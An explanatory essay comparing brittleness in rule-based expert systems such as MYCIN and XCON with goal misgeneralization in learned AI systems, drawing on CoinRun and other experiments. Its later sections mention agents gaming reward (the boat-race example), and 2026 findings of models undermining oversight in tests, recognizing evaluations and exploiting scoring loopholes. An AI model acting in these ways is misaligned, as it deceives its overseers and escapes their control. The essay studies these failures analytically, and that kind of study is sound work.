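# Brittle failure and competent pursuit of the wrong goal in rule-based expert systems

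## How rule-based expert systems reach a conclusion

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying stored if-then rules to the facts of a case. University laboratories developed such programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and many companies adopted them in the 1980s. Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982), in *The Organization of Expert Systems*, call them "knowledge based" because their performance depends on the facts and rules of thumb that experts use. The if-then rules usually come from people, not from training on data. Someone asks a specialist how she works, writes her answers as rules, and corrects the rules until the program's advice is good enough.

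Two of these systems are unusually well documented. One of them, MYCIN, began around 1972 at Stanford University, where the medical student Edward Shortliffe worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the builders' account, describes its task as advising doctors on which drugs to give a patient with a bacterial infection.

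John McDermott at Carnegie-Mellon University started XCON, first named R1, in December 1978 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine. Digital's manufacturing organization used the program regularly from January 1980.

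### Rules, facts and engine

A rule-based expert system has a knowledge base, a working memory and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds rules and facts about the subject, which stay the same from one case to the next. Working memory holds what the user has entered about the current case, such as a patient or an order, and what the system has concluded so far. The inference engine chooses rules and applies them to the facts in working memory.

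Keeping knowledge apart from the engine was a practical decision. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program, worked out the structure of organic molecules. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, the atomic weight of carbon was at first written into DENDRAL's code, and each new element or isotope meant rewriting that code. Once the programmers moved such facts into a table, adding one became trivial, and MYCIN's builders wanted the same convenience for medical judgment.

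In plain English, one MYCIN rule is that if the organism is gram-positive (it keeps the colour of a standard laboratory dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is fairly good evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN had about 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

An if-then rule does not state why its condition and conclusion are connected. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN group's retrospective, points out that the same form carried definitions (every *E. coli* is a gram-negative rod), causes (streptomycin can produce deafness) and correlations (outbreaks of one form of meningitis are associated with crowded living). The inference engine generally treated them all alike. Unlike a definition, a correlation can stop holding when circumstances change, but the form of the rule does not show which of the two it expresses.

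### Backward chaining: from the question to the facts

Backward chaining starts from an open question and looks for rules and facts that would settle it. MYCIN worked mainly this way. Three of its rules, simplified from the account that Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives, are enough to show the procedure:

- Rule A: if the patient has an organism that requires treatment, list the drugs that may work against it and choose the best.
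- Rule B: if an organism is significant, meaning that it is causing real disease, it requires treatment.
- Rule C: if the organism came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, it is probably significant.

A consultation starts with Rule A, whose condition depends on whether any organism requires treatment. Working memory doesn't contain this information, so the engine searches for rules whose conclusions would supply it and finds Rule B. Rule B depends on whether the organism is significant. Rule C can help determine that (the real system had five rules to try at this point), but it requires the site of the culture. No rule concludes anything about the site of a culture, so the engine prompts the doctor for it.

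Suppose the doctor answers "blood", which is normally sterile. This satisfies the condition of Rule C, so the organism counts as probably significant. Rule B then concludes that it requires treatment, and Rule A triggers the choice of a drug. The doctor sees only a sensible question about a blood sample. Meanwhile, one routine checks the conditions of a rule and another searches for missing values, each calling the other as often as necessary. The second routine tries every rule that could bear on a value, rather than stopping at the first that succeeds, because each might add evidence.

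MYCIN had several ways to continue when it was missing a fact. For laboratory results, it asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor did not have the answer. For matters of judgment, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first and asked the doctor only if the rules were inadequate. If the doctor typed "unknown", it ignored any rule that depended on the answer. If it could not recognize an answer, it looked for a synonym, then for a spelling mistake, and finally displayed sample answers and repeated the question. None of these methods tested whether the patient was the kind of patient for whom the experts wrote the rules.

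### Forward chaining: from the facts to whatever follows

Forward chaining works in the opposite direction from backward chaining. The engine starts with the known facts and applies whichever rules match them. This approach suited XCON because each order came with a list of parts, and the task was to configure a computer system from them.

Here is a small assembly problem modelled on the constraints that McDermott describes. A customer has ordered a multiplexer, a module through which several terminals connect to the computer. The order includes a backplane (a frame of slots that modules plug into) with room for the multiplexer, but the multiplexer also needs space on a cabinet's panel, and the only cabinet is full. The rules are:

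- Rule 1: if a multiplexer has no place yet, a suitable backplane has enough free slots, and no check of panel space is under way, begin a check of panel space.
- Rule 2: if a check is under way and no cabinet on the order has enough panel space, add a cabinet to the order.
- Rule 3: if a check is under way and some cabinet has enough panel space, reserve the space, put the multiplexer in the backplane and end the check.

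On the first cycle, only Rule 1 matches, and it adds to working memory the fact that a check is under way. Rule 2 then matches because of that fact and because the existing cabinet is full, and it adds a second cabinet to the order. On the third cycle, Rule 3 matches and puts the multiplexer into its slot. On the fourth, no rule matches, so the engine stops.

In *The Formative Years*, McDermott (1981) estimates that a real order typically took 1,000 steps, with three possible paths at each on average. Often several rules matched at once and it didn't matter which was applied first. When it did, XCON applied the more specific rule, meaning one that used all the facts another rule used plus others. Programmers could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule for it without changing the general rule.

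Unlike MYCIN's engine, a forward-chaining engine is not trying to answer a particular question, so it has nothing to ask the user when no rule matches. XCON's engine repeated its cycle until no rule matched or an action explicitly halted it. Within each subtask, McDermott took the lack of a match to mean that the program had done all it could. This is reasonable when the rules are complete, but when they are not, the engine cannot distinguish a finished job from one for which nobody wrote the next rule.

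### Certainty factors

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, and several rules may point to the same organism. MYCIN handled this by storing a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1, with every conclusion. A value of 1 meant that the conclusion was definitely true, and −1 meant that the evidence had effectively disproved it. Zero meant either that there was no evidence or that the evidence for and against was balanced.

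Each rule also had a certainty factor, which the expert supplied. To apply a rule, the engine multiplied this factor by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. In Shortliffe's example, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 has three conditions, which hold with certainty 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The conclusion therefore gets a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

When two rules both support a conclusion, the engine combines their positive factors like this:

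CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second adds half of that. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total can't exceed 1 however many rules add partial support.

Conflicting evidence needs a different formula. Under the one in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), factors of 0.6 and −0.5 combine to 0.2. Stefik and colleagues describe MYCIN as adding the evidence for and against, which would give 0.1. MYCIN would not treat the conclusion as known in either case, because it required a certainty above 0.2, a threshold its builders chose by experiment.

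A certainty factor measures how much evidence should change someone's belief, whereas a probability states how strong the belief is after the change, so a certainty factor of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance. MYCIN's builders had doctors enter their certainty as a whole number from −10 to 10, partly to discourage comparison with probabilities.

Heckerman makes the difference exact with the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For evidence in favour, the certainty factor corresponds to (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.8 means that λ = 5 and the evidence multiplies the odds by five. If an organism had a 1 percent chance beforehand, the evidence raises its probability to just under 5 percent; if it had a 50 percent chance, the probability rises to about 83 percent. This also explains the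 rule for combining certainty factors, which is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2, whose product of 5 corresponds to a combined factor of 0.8.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Often they are not. Heckerman's example is radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people died in the Chernobyl disaster. If all the reports come from one source, they are together little more evidence than a single report, but the formula counts each at full strength.

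Chains of rules can also lead to wrong conclusions. Heckerman imagines a Mr. Holmes whose neighbours telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. One rule leads from the calls to the alarm, another from the alarm to a burglary, and the two calls together support a burglary to the degree of 0.94. Suppose earthquakes also set off the alarm. A radio report of an earthquake then makes the alarm more likely, the burglary rule applies, and by the same arithmetic the report alone supports a burglary to about 0.94. But an earthquake would explain the alarm and make a burglary *less* likely. The burglary rule was sensible for the situation its author had in mind, but the engine applied it in a different one because its condition was met.

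Heckerman concludes that certainty factors are no more useful than the crude probability models they were meant to improve on. Shortliffe partly came to agree, and *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, recommends a successor based on probability theory. These criticisms concern the arithmetic, though, and good rules can work despite imperfect arithmetic if the cases stay close to those people used to tune the rules.

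### Where the rules come from

The tuning is part of knowledge engineering, the work of getting rules from experts and correcting them against cases. It begins with interviews, in which a programmer (the "knowledge engineer") learns the vocabulary of the field and the expert learns what a rule can express. The programmer then writes a first set of rules and runs some cases. The expert points out errors in the results, and the two of them change or add rules and run the cases again.

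*Knowledge Engineering* describes the testing loop that MYCIN's builders settled on. After each change, the engineer reran old cases in overnight batches to see whether the new rule had made previously correct advice wrong. If it had not, the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and the loop started over. They stopped when a substantial number of cases produced no problems.

XCON grew in the same way. In April 1979, McDermott had a prototype of about 250 rules. He gave it orders, showed the output to Digital's configuration experts and asked what was wrong. An expert who spotted one mistake would usually think of related situations, so a single objection could produce several rules. By the end of September there were about 750. The April prototype could already configure simple systems, and McDermott was surprised that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic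 task.

The builders of MYCIN had hoped that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but this turned out to be only partly true. Some experts wanted to see similar rules before they could put a number on a new one, and sometimes they had to understand how the engine would use the new rule. Even so, the method produced programs that specialists respected. Rules gathered this way cover what the experts thought to mention and what came up in the test cases.

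When a case falls outside what its hand-written rules cover, does an expert system fail incoherently, or can it still competently pursue a result nobody wanted? If it fails incoherently, does writing rules by hand remove the danger of competent pursuit of the wrong goal, or only trade it for lost capability?

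## Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal: two failures defined

A program that does well on familiar cases can fail on new ones in two ways. It may lose its competence and stop doing anything useful, which is a capability failure, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal its designers never wanted. Alignment researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization when the system learned its behaviour from training.

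In 2022, two research groups published definitions that distinguish losing competence from competently pursuing the wrong goal. They drew the distinction for neural networks, and whether it fits hand-written rules at all is a separate question. The definitions agree about the clearest cases but disagree about others, including some that somewhat resemble rule-based programs.

### Able to do the task but doing something else

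*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search through a family of functions from inputs to outputs for one that scores well on the training cases. Often several functions score well, and two of them may give different outputs on new cases. Which one the system learns then depends on chance and on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions before others. If the system learns the function that does badly on the new cases, it misgeneralizes.

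One of their examples is small enough to work by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It gives each flight a score:

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight. Alice's preferences correspond to a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and flying at night. In one training case she picks a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 give them scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the non-stop flight still ranks first. An assistant with those weights gets every training case right even though it favours expensive night flights.

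We can add a new case to theirs, in which the assistant chooses between a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 8. Alice would take the day flight, which she values at −4, against −11 for the night flight. The assistant uses the same competent arithmetic as before but books the night flight, which it scores at 10, against 4 for the day flight.

For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues require three things to hold in the new setting:

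- The system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A system's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if the system, as it stands, performs the corresponding task well. It need not represent the goal or want anything.

The first condition needs a test of capability, and they offer a provisional one. A system is capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or a little extra training. For the flight assistant, they count a change to the three weights as quick tuning. By that standard, the assistant can choose the most expensive flight, because some setting of the weights does this, but it can't choose the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because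 it has no feature for daytime flights. They admit that it is hard to say what counts as quick. This matters because the same failure changes category if someone allows a larger adjustment.

Both kinds of failure appear in an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape full of obstacles. The order changes each time, and the agent doesn't know it at the start. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which uses reward and penalty, and rewarded it only for visiting the correct next sphere. During training, a partner program called the "expert" often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

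When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. Then they restored the view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, steering past every obstacle and collecting one penalty after another. The penalties were among its inputs, so it had the information to change course. It finished well below zero, whereas an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

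The agent's navigation shows that much of its competence survived. But the first condition also requires that a little tuning would get the agent to stop following and find the right order by trial. Good navigation makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Agent or device

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the behaviour looks aimed at a goal, instead of using the tuning test. They build on a distinction between agents and devices that their co-author Laurent Orseau published with others in 2018. An *agent* acts to gain some reward, while a *device* just responds to each observation according to a fixed table of actions, which may include some randomness.

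Take a trajectory τ, the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. The researchers calculate how probable τ would be if an agent had produced it, and how probable if a device had:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over the possible rewards R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d), summed over the possible devices d

P(R) and P(d) are the weights on each reward and each device before anyone looks at the behaviour. A system's goal misgeneralizes if the system earns low reward in the new environment and P(τ | agent) is on average greater than P(τ | device). If the reward is low and P(τ | device) is greater on average, the failure is one of capability.

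Suppose a game character should collect a coin, and consider two runs that both miss it. The likelihoods here are invented:

| Explanation | Run 1: clears new obstacles and reaches the right-hand end | Run 2: jumps on the spot against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that seeks the coin | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Agent that seeks the right-hand end | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Device that replays memorized moves | 0.003 | 0.019 |
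| Device that presses keys at random | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With equal weights, the agent explanations of Run 1 average 0.021 and the device explanations 0.002, so Run 1 is goal misgeneralization. For Run 2, the averages are 0.001 and 0.010, so it is a capability failure. We can also use these numbers to infer the goal behind Run 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the run is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R), so the probability of seeking the right-hand end is 0.040 / 0.042, or about 95 percent.

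If we add a third device, "if something is in the way, jump; otherwise move right," and it would produce Run 1 with probability 0.090, the three devices average 0.031. That is higher than 0.021, so the verdict on Run 1 reverses even though the run hasn't changed. The new device is a two-rule program that an expert system's author might write. How much weight such programs should get in advance therefore matters when we apply the definition to rule-based systems.

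Langosco and colleagues did the calculation in a 20-by-20 grid world. They constructed paths to imitate different kinds of policy instead of taking them from a trained network. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be. The probability was only about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorized route and then followed it. The formula sorted these cases correctly, but the devices it considered observed little more than the kind of square in front of them, so they could not easily imitate purposeful travel. The researchers concede that useful weights over goals are generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments.

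### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. The network trained on 100,000 generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few. But in all of these levels, the coin was at the right-hand end.

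The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still ran and dodged its way to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same place, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen by treating the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than an agent ignoring it would. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The coin had little effect on the agent's behavior, perhaps none.

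Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they scattered the coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and an agent trained this way went on to collect coins anywhere.

The experimenters knew what to vary because they had chosen to change the coin's position. According to Shah and colleagues, the central difficulty with more varied training is that someone has to anticipate which constant features of the training cases will change later. An expert who corrects rules against old cases has much the same problem.

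Langosco and colleagues also set out two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. First, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it afterwards. Second, the training must be varied enough for the system's skills to carry over to new situations. A system without such skills tends to memorize sequences of actions and then fail incompetently. If an expert system's skills rarely extend beyond the cases its builders had in mind, that alone would make competent pursuit of the wrong goal rare.

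### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose the coin really is invisible to the network in the new levels. The agent runs expertly to the right-hand end and scores badly. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and the behaviour is clearly aimed at something. Shah and colleagues would first ask whether quick tuning could get the agent to collect coins it can't see. Presumably it couldn't, so they would class this as a capability failure. They added their first condition to exclude such cases.

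Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

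They classify this as goal misgeneralization, with "ask at least one question, then compute the answer" as the unintended goal. One could as easily call it a two-step routine. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition covers only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly apply to Gopher, but a similar comparison might well favour describing Gopher as a device following a routine rather than an agent pursuing a goal.

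Shah and colleagues' definition is easier to apply to rule-based programs because it needs neither a reward signal nor a probability for every possible goal. But it lets a program count as having a goal rather easily. The comparison with a device helps guard against crediting a routine with a purpose too quickly.

### When a set of rules has a goal

Shah and colleagues took their notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Taking this stance means treating something as if it had beliefs and aims, predicting what it would sensibly do given those, and checking whether the prediction comes true. People do this routinely when they play against a chess program. Dennett considers the stance justified as long as it predicts well, whether or not anyone can find a belief or a desire inside the machine.

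Almost anything meets a low enough standard of this kind. For example, a falling stone reliably reaches the ground. Shah and colleagues therefore ask that their examples involve a nontrivial task on which the system does nearly as well as possible.

Dennett also made much of a digger wasp that seems purposeful until someone interferes. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, leaves it there, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again, and may do so dozens of times. "It wants to stock its burrow" and "it carries out these steps in this order" predict the same thing until the cricket moves. (The wasps are not all alike. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who did the experiment, also found a colony that gave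 up the repetition after two or three rounds.)

One way to test for a goal is to block the usual route and see whether the system reaches the same result by another. A rule-based program can do this to some extent. If MYCIN lacks a fact that one rule needs, its engine still tries the other rules that bear on the same question. XCON adds a cabinet when the existing one is full. But in each case a person foresaw the obstacle and wrote a rule for it. A more telling test would block the route in a way that no rule covers and see whether the rules together still reach the result.

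Tests like this can also show which goal to attribute to an agent. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall. The part that selected moves had learned a different proxy from the part that evaluated them, so no single wrong goal described the whole network.

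A system's behavior can also fall between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a wrong one. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for points and shields for protection from monsters. They trained it on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result, though it still collected some.

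Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. The program PlaNet, for example, learns a model of its surroundings. At every step it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the reward, and refines its plan towards the better sequences. The place to look for its goal is the part that estimates reward.

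It is much harder to tell whether a single network plans when nobody designed it to. Ngo and colleagues report some evidence that the components of planning can arise anyway. For example, networks for a simple car-racing game learned to predict the outcomes of actions as a by-product. They also cite work from 2023 in which researchers examined the internals of small networks similar to language models and found an objective and a simple procedure for optimizing it. They considered it an important open question how far existing networks plan in this way. A rule-based system is much easier to inspect, because one can read its rules and check whether any of them predict consequences and use those predictions to choose actions.

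Writers on alignment disagree about whether "misaligned" describes a system's goals or its behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, with Joe Carlsmith, who applies it to unintended behaviour that stems from problems with a system's objectives. There are many records of how old expert systems behaved, but any goal is usually a later reader's inference.

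### Goal misgeneralization is not a specification error

Building a system involves three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they write down, and the one the finished system's behaviour serves. Shah and colleagues take this division from earlier work and use it to separate two faults that people often confuse. In a specification error, the written objective differs from what the designers want. In goal misgeneralization, the system's behaviour serves a different objective from the written one, which may itself be good. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction and treats both faults as ways in which people could lose control of an AI system.

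The standard example of a specification error comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, expecting this to make it race. Instead, the agent went round in a circle, crashing and catching fire, and scored points without finishing the course (Hadshar, 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*).

Langosco and colleagues give a way to tell the two apart. The boat scored very well on the objective its designers wrote down, while the CoinRun agent scored badly on its designers' objective because it was pursuing something else. Making this distinction requires knowing what the written objective was and how well the system scored on it, and sometimes nobody has that information.

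InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative in all circumstances, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, which would be a specification error. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were probably inconsistent. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

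### Is it worse to fail competently?

Both groups consider competent pursuit of the wrong goal the more dangerous failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. The anti-expert experiment demonstrates this on a small scale, since the agent that kept its skills did much worse than one acting at random.

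Ngo and colleagues add that the usual remedy can do harm in a system that, like PlaNet, plans with a model of the world and a model of reward. A better world model should make the system less prone to capability failures, but if the reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

This argument is about how bad failures can get, and it doesn't rank individual failures. A language model that asks what 6 is wastes a few seconds. A medical program that loses its competence and recommends the wrong drug can kill someone, and it would be strange to call that "only" an accident. The argument shows that a more competent system can do more in pursuit of a wrong goal, so it applies most strongly to systems that can plan, act in the world and get around obstacles. It applies less strongly to a program that advises a doctor, because that program can do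 less on its own.

Hadshar raises a more awkward objection, that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice. Her example is an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, evidently because rulers and malignant lesions went together in its training images. Shah and colleagues say this can be read as goal misgeneralization, since the goal was to detect tumours and the classifier competently detects rulers. Hadshar points out that a classifier that has learned to look for rulers will also fail to predict malignancy on more varied images, so its capability has failed too.

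The quick-tuning test could in principle settle the matter, if someone checked whether a little retraining would get the classifier to recognize tumours without rulers. But it may be too late to run that experiment on a system that is no longer in operation. Hadshar also concludes that people are unlikely to use a system in the first place if its badly wrong goal comes with visible incompetence.

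Her other objection is that behaviour alone can't establish which goal a system has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the paper by Shah and colleagues, said in an interview for Hadshar's review that an example researchers present as a system with the wrong goal may only show a system following the wrong heuristic. Hadshar also gives the reply that if a capable system reliably behaves as though it had a wrong goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside. This reply is fair for a system that overcomes varied obstacles. It is much weaker for a system that repeats one habit, because saying the system has a "wrong goal" adds nothing to a description of the habit.

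### Evidence from current general-purpose systems

In 2023, Hadshar judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be weak. All the examples she found came from demonstrations rather than systems in ordinary use, and she found no case of real-world harm. Shah and colleagues had already said that many of their examples were built to show the effect, and so are little help in estimating how often it happens.

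The assessment had not changed much by 2026. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control over AI, including goal misgeneralization. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. The team classed goal misgeneralization as "weakly plausible" and described the evidence as confined to narrow experiments, a small number of studies, or both.

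"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence and doesn't mean "improbable". The reviewers mostly object that the experiments are too artificial. No study of any of the eight properties did well on whether its findings would hold in real use. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which should favour striking positive results, but the grade was still low. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review can't settle anything about models released in 2026.

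The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as a system correctly following an objective in training but applying it in unintended ways elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. Neither description includes the condition that the system could have achieved the intended goal. The 2025 wording also suggests that the system has one objective and later misapplies it, whereas the CoinRun agent had learned a different objective from the start. The 2026 wording avoids this problem, but on its own it would cover many ordinary mistakes.

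The 2026 edition's example is the CoinRun experiment, from 2022. The new findings it reports since January 2025 concern other matters: models plan better, undermine oversight more capably in tests, often recognize that they are being tested, and find more loopholes that earn a high score without doing the job. Exploiting a loophole in the scoring is closer to the boat race than to the coin. So the evidence of misbehaviour in general-purpose systems has grown, but little of the new evidence is of goal misgeneralization. According to the same edition, researchers are still working to formalize the mechanism.

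### Four questions to ask about a failure

With evidence this thin and categories this close together, the label matters less than the facts behind it. Four questions bring out those facts for an expert system that failed on an unfamiliar case:

1. **Was the specification correct?** This means comparing what the designers wrote down with what they wanted. If the program did well by a faulty objective or rule, the fault is a specification error.
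2. **Was competence kept?** The program should have done something skilful in the new case. A conclusion in the usual format isn't enough, since an inference engine will produce one from poor rules too.
3. **Could the system have achieved the intended goal?** The nearest thing to quick tuning is a small change to the rules, and it matters whether the knowledge was already there or someone would have had to supply it.
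4. **Does another goal explain the behaviour better than a fixed routine?** The best evidence is a case in which the goal and the routine predict different actions, for instance because something blocks the usual route.

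## What brittleness is, and whether users notice it

In the early 1980s, researchers began to describe expert systems as "brittle". John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) uses the word to mean that the systems are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they usually don't recognize their own limitations. McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, and he blamed both faults on the lack of it.

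The two faults affect different people. Difficulty of extension is mostly a problem for the builders, who have to write more rules. Failure to detect when a case is outside the program's limits is a problem for the user, who gets advice based on rules that don't fit the case, without any warning. A program could have one fault without the other. If it rejected every case outside its intended range, it might be very hard to extend and still do little harm.

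### Why rules leave out their own limits

McCarthy begins with what a program can have information about, which he calls its ontology. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even its representation of patients was limited, since it collected many facts about the current patient but couldn't compare one patient with another. A program like this can't conclude that a patient is too sick for the usual advice, because it has no way to represent that.

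In *Research on Expert Systems* (1981), Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the features of state-of-the-art expert systems. He added that the programs gave little guidance on whether a new problem was appropriate for them.

The way people write rules makes this worse. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that systems like MYCIN contain knowledge specialized for a single task, often without a statement of its limits. They want the knowledge engineer to work out with the expert, as part of the design, where the knowledge stops applying. That is difficult because experts rarely need to state those limits. A specialist in blood infections, for example, doesn't need to say that the advice assumes a living patient.

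According to Bobrow and colleagues, human experts use specialized shortcuts for common cases and fall back on reasoning from fundamentals only in difficult or unusual ones. MYCIN had only the shortcuts. It had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment helps to cure those diseases. Doctors can also refer a patient to another specialist when a case exceeds their own knowledge.

Testing is unlikely to fill the gap. Bobrow and colleagues advise against building an expert system for problems that come up only once every six months, partly because test cases are hard to get. But a system built for common problems will also be given rare ones, which its builders had the least chance to test.

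Douglas Lenat and John Holland are also closely associated with the idea of brittleness, but they drew opposite lessons from it. Lenat, like McCarthy, thought the programs lacked common knowledge about the world, so he started a project called Cyc to have people write it down. Holland's 1986 essay *Escaping Brittleness* emphasized how much human intervention the programs needed after even a slight change of subject. He wanted systems that would generate their own rules and keep the ones that produced good results. His remedy matters for the comparison with goal misgeneralization because a system that chooses rules by their results can also learn a proxy for the intended goal. Lenat's remedy keeps people in charge of the rules, but the system still lacks whatever they forget to write down.

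A brittle expert system can still tolerate some missing facts. Buchanan explains that builders protected their programs through redundancy. If several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, the program can lose one or two without much damage. This works well for a lost laboratory result, but it doesn't help when all the rules share an assumption that has stopped being true. If every rule assumes that the patient is an adult, for example, they all fail together when the patient is a baby, however many rules there are.

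### Four ways to fail outside the intended range

Brittleness concerns where a system fails and whether it detects that it has left its range. A brittle failure can be coherent, though people often talk as if brittle systems fail incoherently. A failure is incoherent if its parts don't fit together, so that no goal and no consistent picture of the case would account for them. The agent in the last section that got stuck when its view was upside down failed in this way. Expert systems outside their range can do at least four things.

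An expert system can fail by **refusing the input**. When a user entered a bacterium that wasn't on MYCIN's list, it replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy's example is Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. This reply is coherent, and it is probably the safest of the four failures. But MYCIN had detected only that the name was missing from its list. A doctor in a hurry might enter the closest name on the list instead, and MYCIN would then proceed as usual.

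**An expert system can stop with an incomplete answer.** A forward-chaining engine stops when no rule matches, whether or not the job is done. MYCIN did better, Buchanan reports, because it told the user when too many facts were missing for it to reach a reliable conclusion. Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper path of a copier, went further. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so when a design broke one of Pride's constraints and its stored advice didn't lead to an acceptable change, it asked the engineer for guidance. All three behaviors are orderly, and the user can see that something is missing. But Pride could ask for help only when a design broke a constraint that someone had written.

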